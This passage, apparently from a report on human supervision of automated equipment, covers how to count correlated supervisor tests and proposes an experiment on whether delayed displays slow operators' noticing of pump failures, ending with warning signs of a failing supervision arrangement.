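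equivalent independent tests = tests / (1 + 0.13 × (tests per person − 1))

When results from the same supervisor are correlated, thirty tests on three supervisors can count as only about 14 independent tests. If no failures are missed, the upper limit on the miss rate then rises from 9.5 to about 20 percent. Thirty supervisors with one test each would still count as 30. Spreading the tests also keeps them rare for each person, but it can't show whether a particular supervisor is much worse than the rest.

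### An experiment on delay and noticing

A site's own test shows whether its arrangement works, but not whether people notice failures more slowly because the information is late. To find out, researchers would have to vary the delay separately from the other likely causes. A suitable experiment could vary four things:

| What varies | Conditions | Who gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Information delay | None, 2 minutes or 10 minutes | One per participant |
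| Update interval | 10 seconds or 2 minutes | One per participant |
| Time on watch | Failure in the first 20 minutes or after 90 minutes | Both for every participant |
| Type of failure | Sudden stop or slow decline | Both for every participant |

Each of the six combinations of delay and update interval would have 40 participants, for a total of 240. Each participant would supervise a simulated pump in eight two-hour sessions. Four sessions would contain one failure each, covering every combination of failure timing and type, and the other four would contain none. The order of the sessions would be random.

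Participants would have to know the delay and give routine orders, such as changing the pump's speed, whose effects they would see late. Otherwise, a constant delay would not change what they saw.

The main measurement is the time from when a failure first appears on the display to when the operator recognizes it. For a slow decline, the researchers have to decide beforehand what counts as the first appearance, for example the moment when a cumulative-sum test would raise an alarm. They would then compare groups with different delays but the same update interval.

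| Effect of a longer delay | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No change after the failure appears | The delay only postpones the evidence |
| Longer wait before the first look | People check the display less often |
| Longer time from first look to recognition | People find late readings harder to interpret, or pay less attention to them |

If participants without a delay missed 20 percent of failures, an experiment of this size would have a little over an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 32 percent in the ten-minute groups. This estimate allows for the same clustering as in the airport study. A much smaller effect could easily go undetected.

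The experiment should include time on watch because its effect seems to depend on the setting. In a simulated radar task described by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, air traffic controllers and other people took longer to detect targets after 90 minutes. Pigeau found a weaker decline among radar operators at work than laboratory studies had reported. In the four-month airport study, detection fell over sessions of up to an hour only when screeners had many bags to examine. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no fall in cancer detection as 360 experts examined up to 200 women's mammograms without a long break. The experts worked at their own pace, which a supervisor of a running machine usually can't do.

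Students could take part in this experiment, since Wu and colleagues consider inexperienced participants suitable for testing many conditions and finding general rules. Even four failures in eight sessions is far more than most supervisors see, so the researchers should also analyse each participant's first failure separately.

### Signs that an arrangement fails

- A supervisor who responds at once is still too late to prevent the harm.
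- The display looks normal after the tester cuts the link.
- Supervisors often look at the failed reading without noticing anything wrong.
- They catch familiar test failures but miss new kinds.
- They miss many more failures at night, when they are busy, or when tests become rarer.
- They raise so many false alarms that the people who receive them stop responding.
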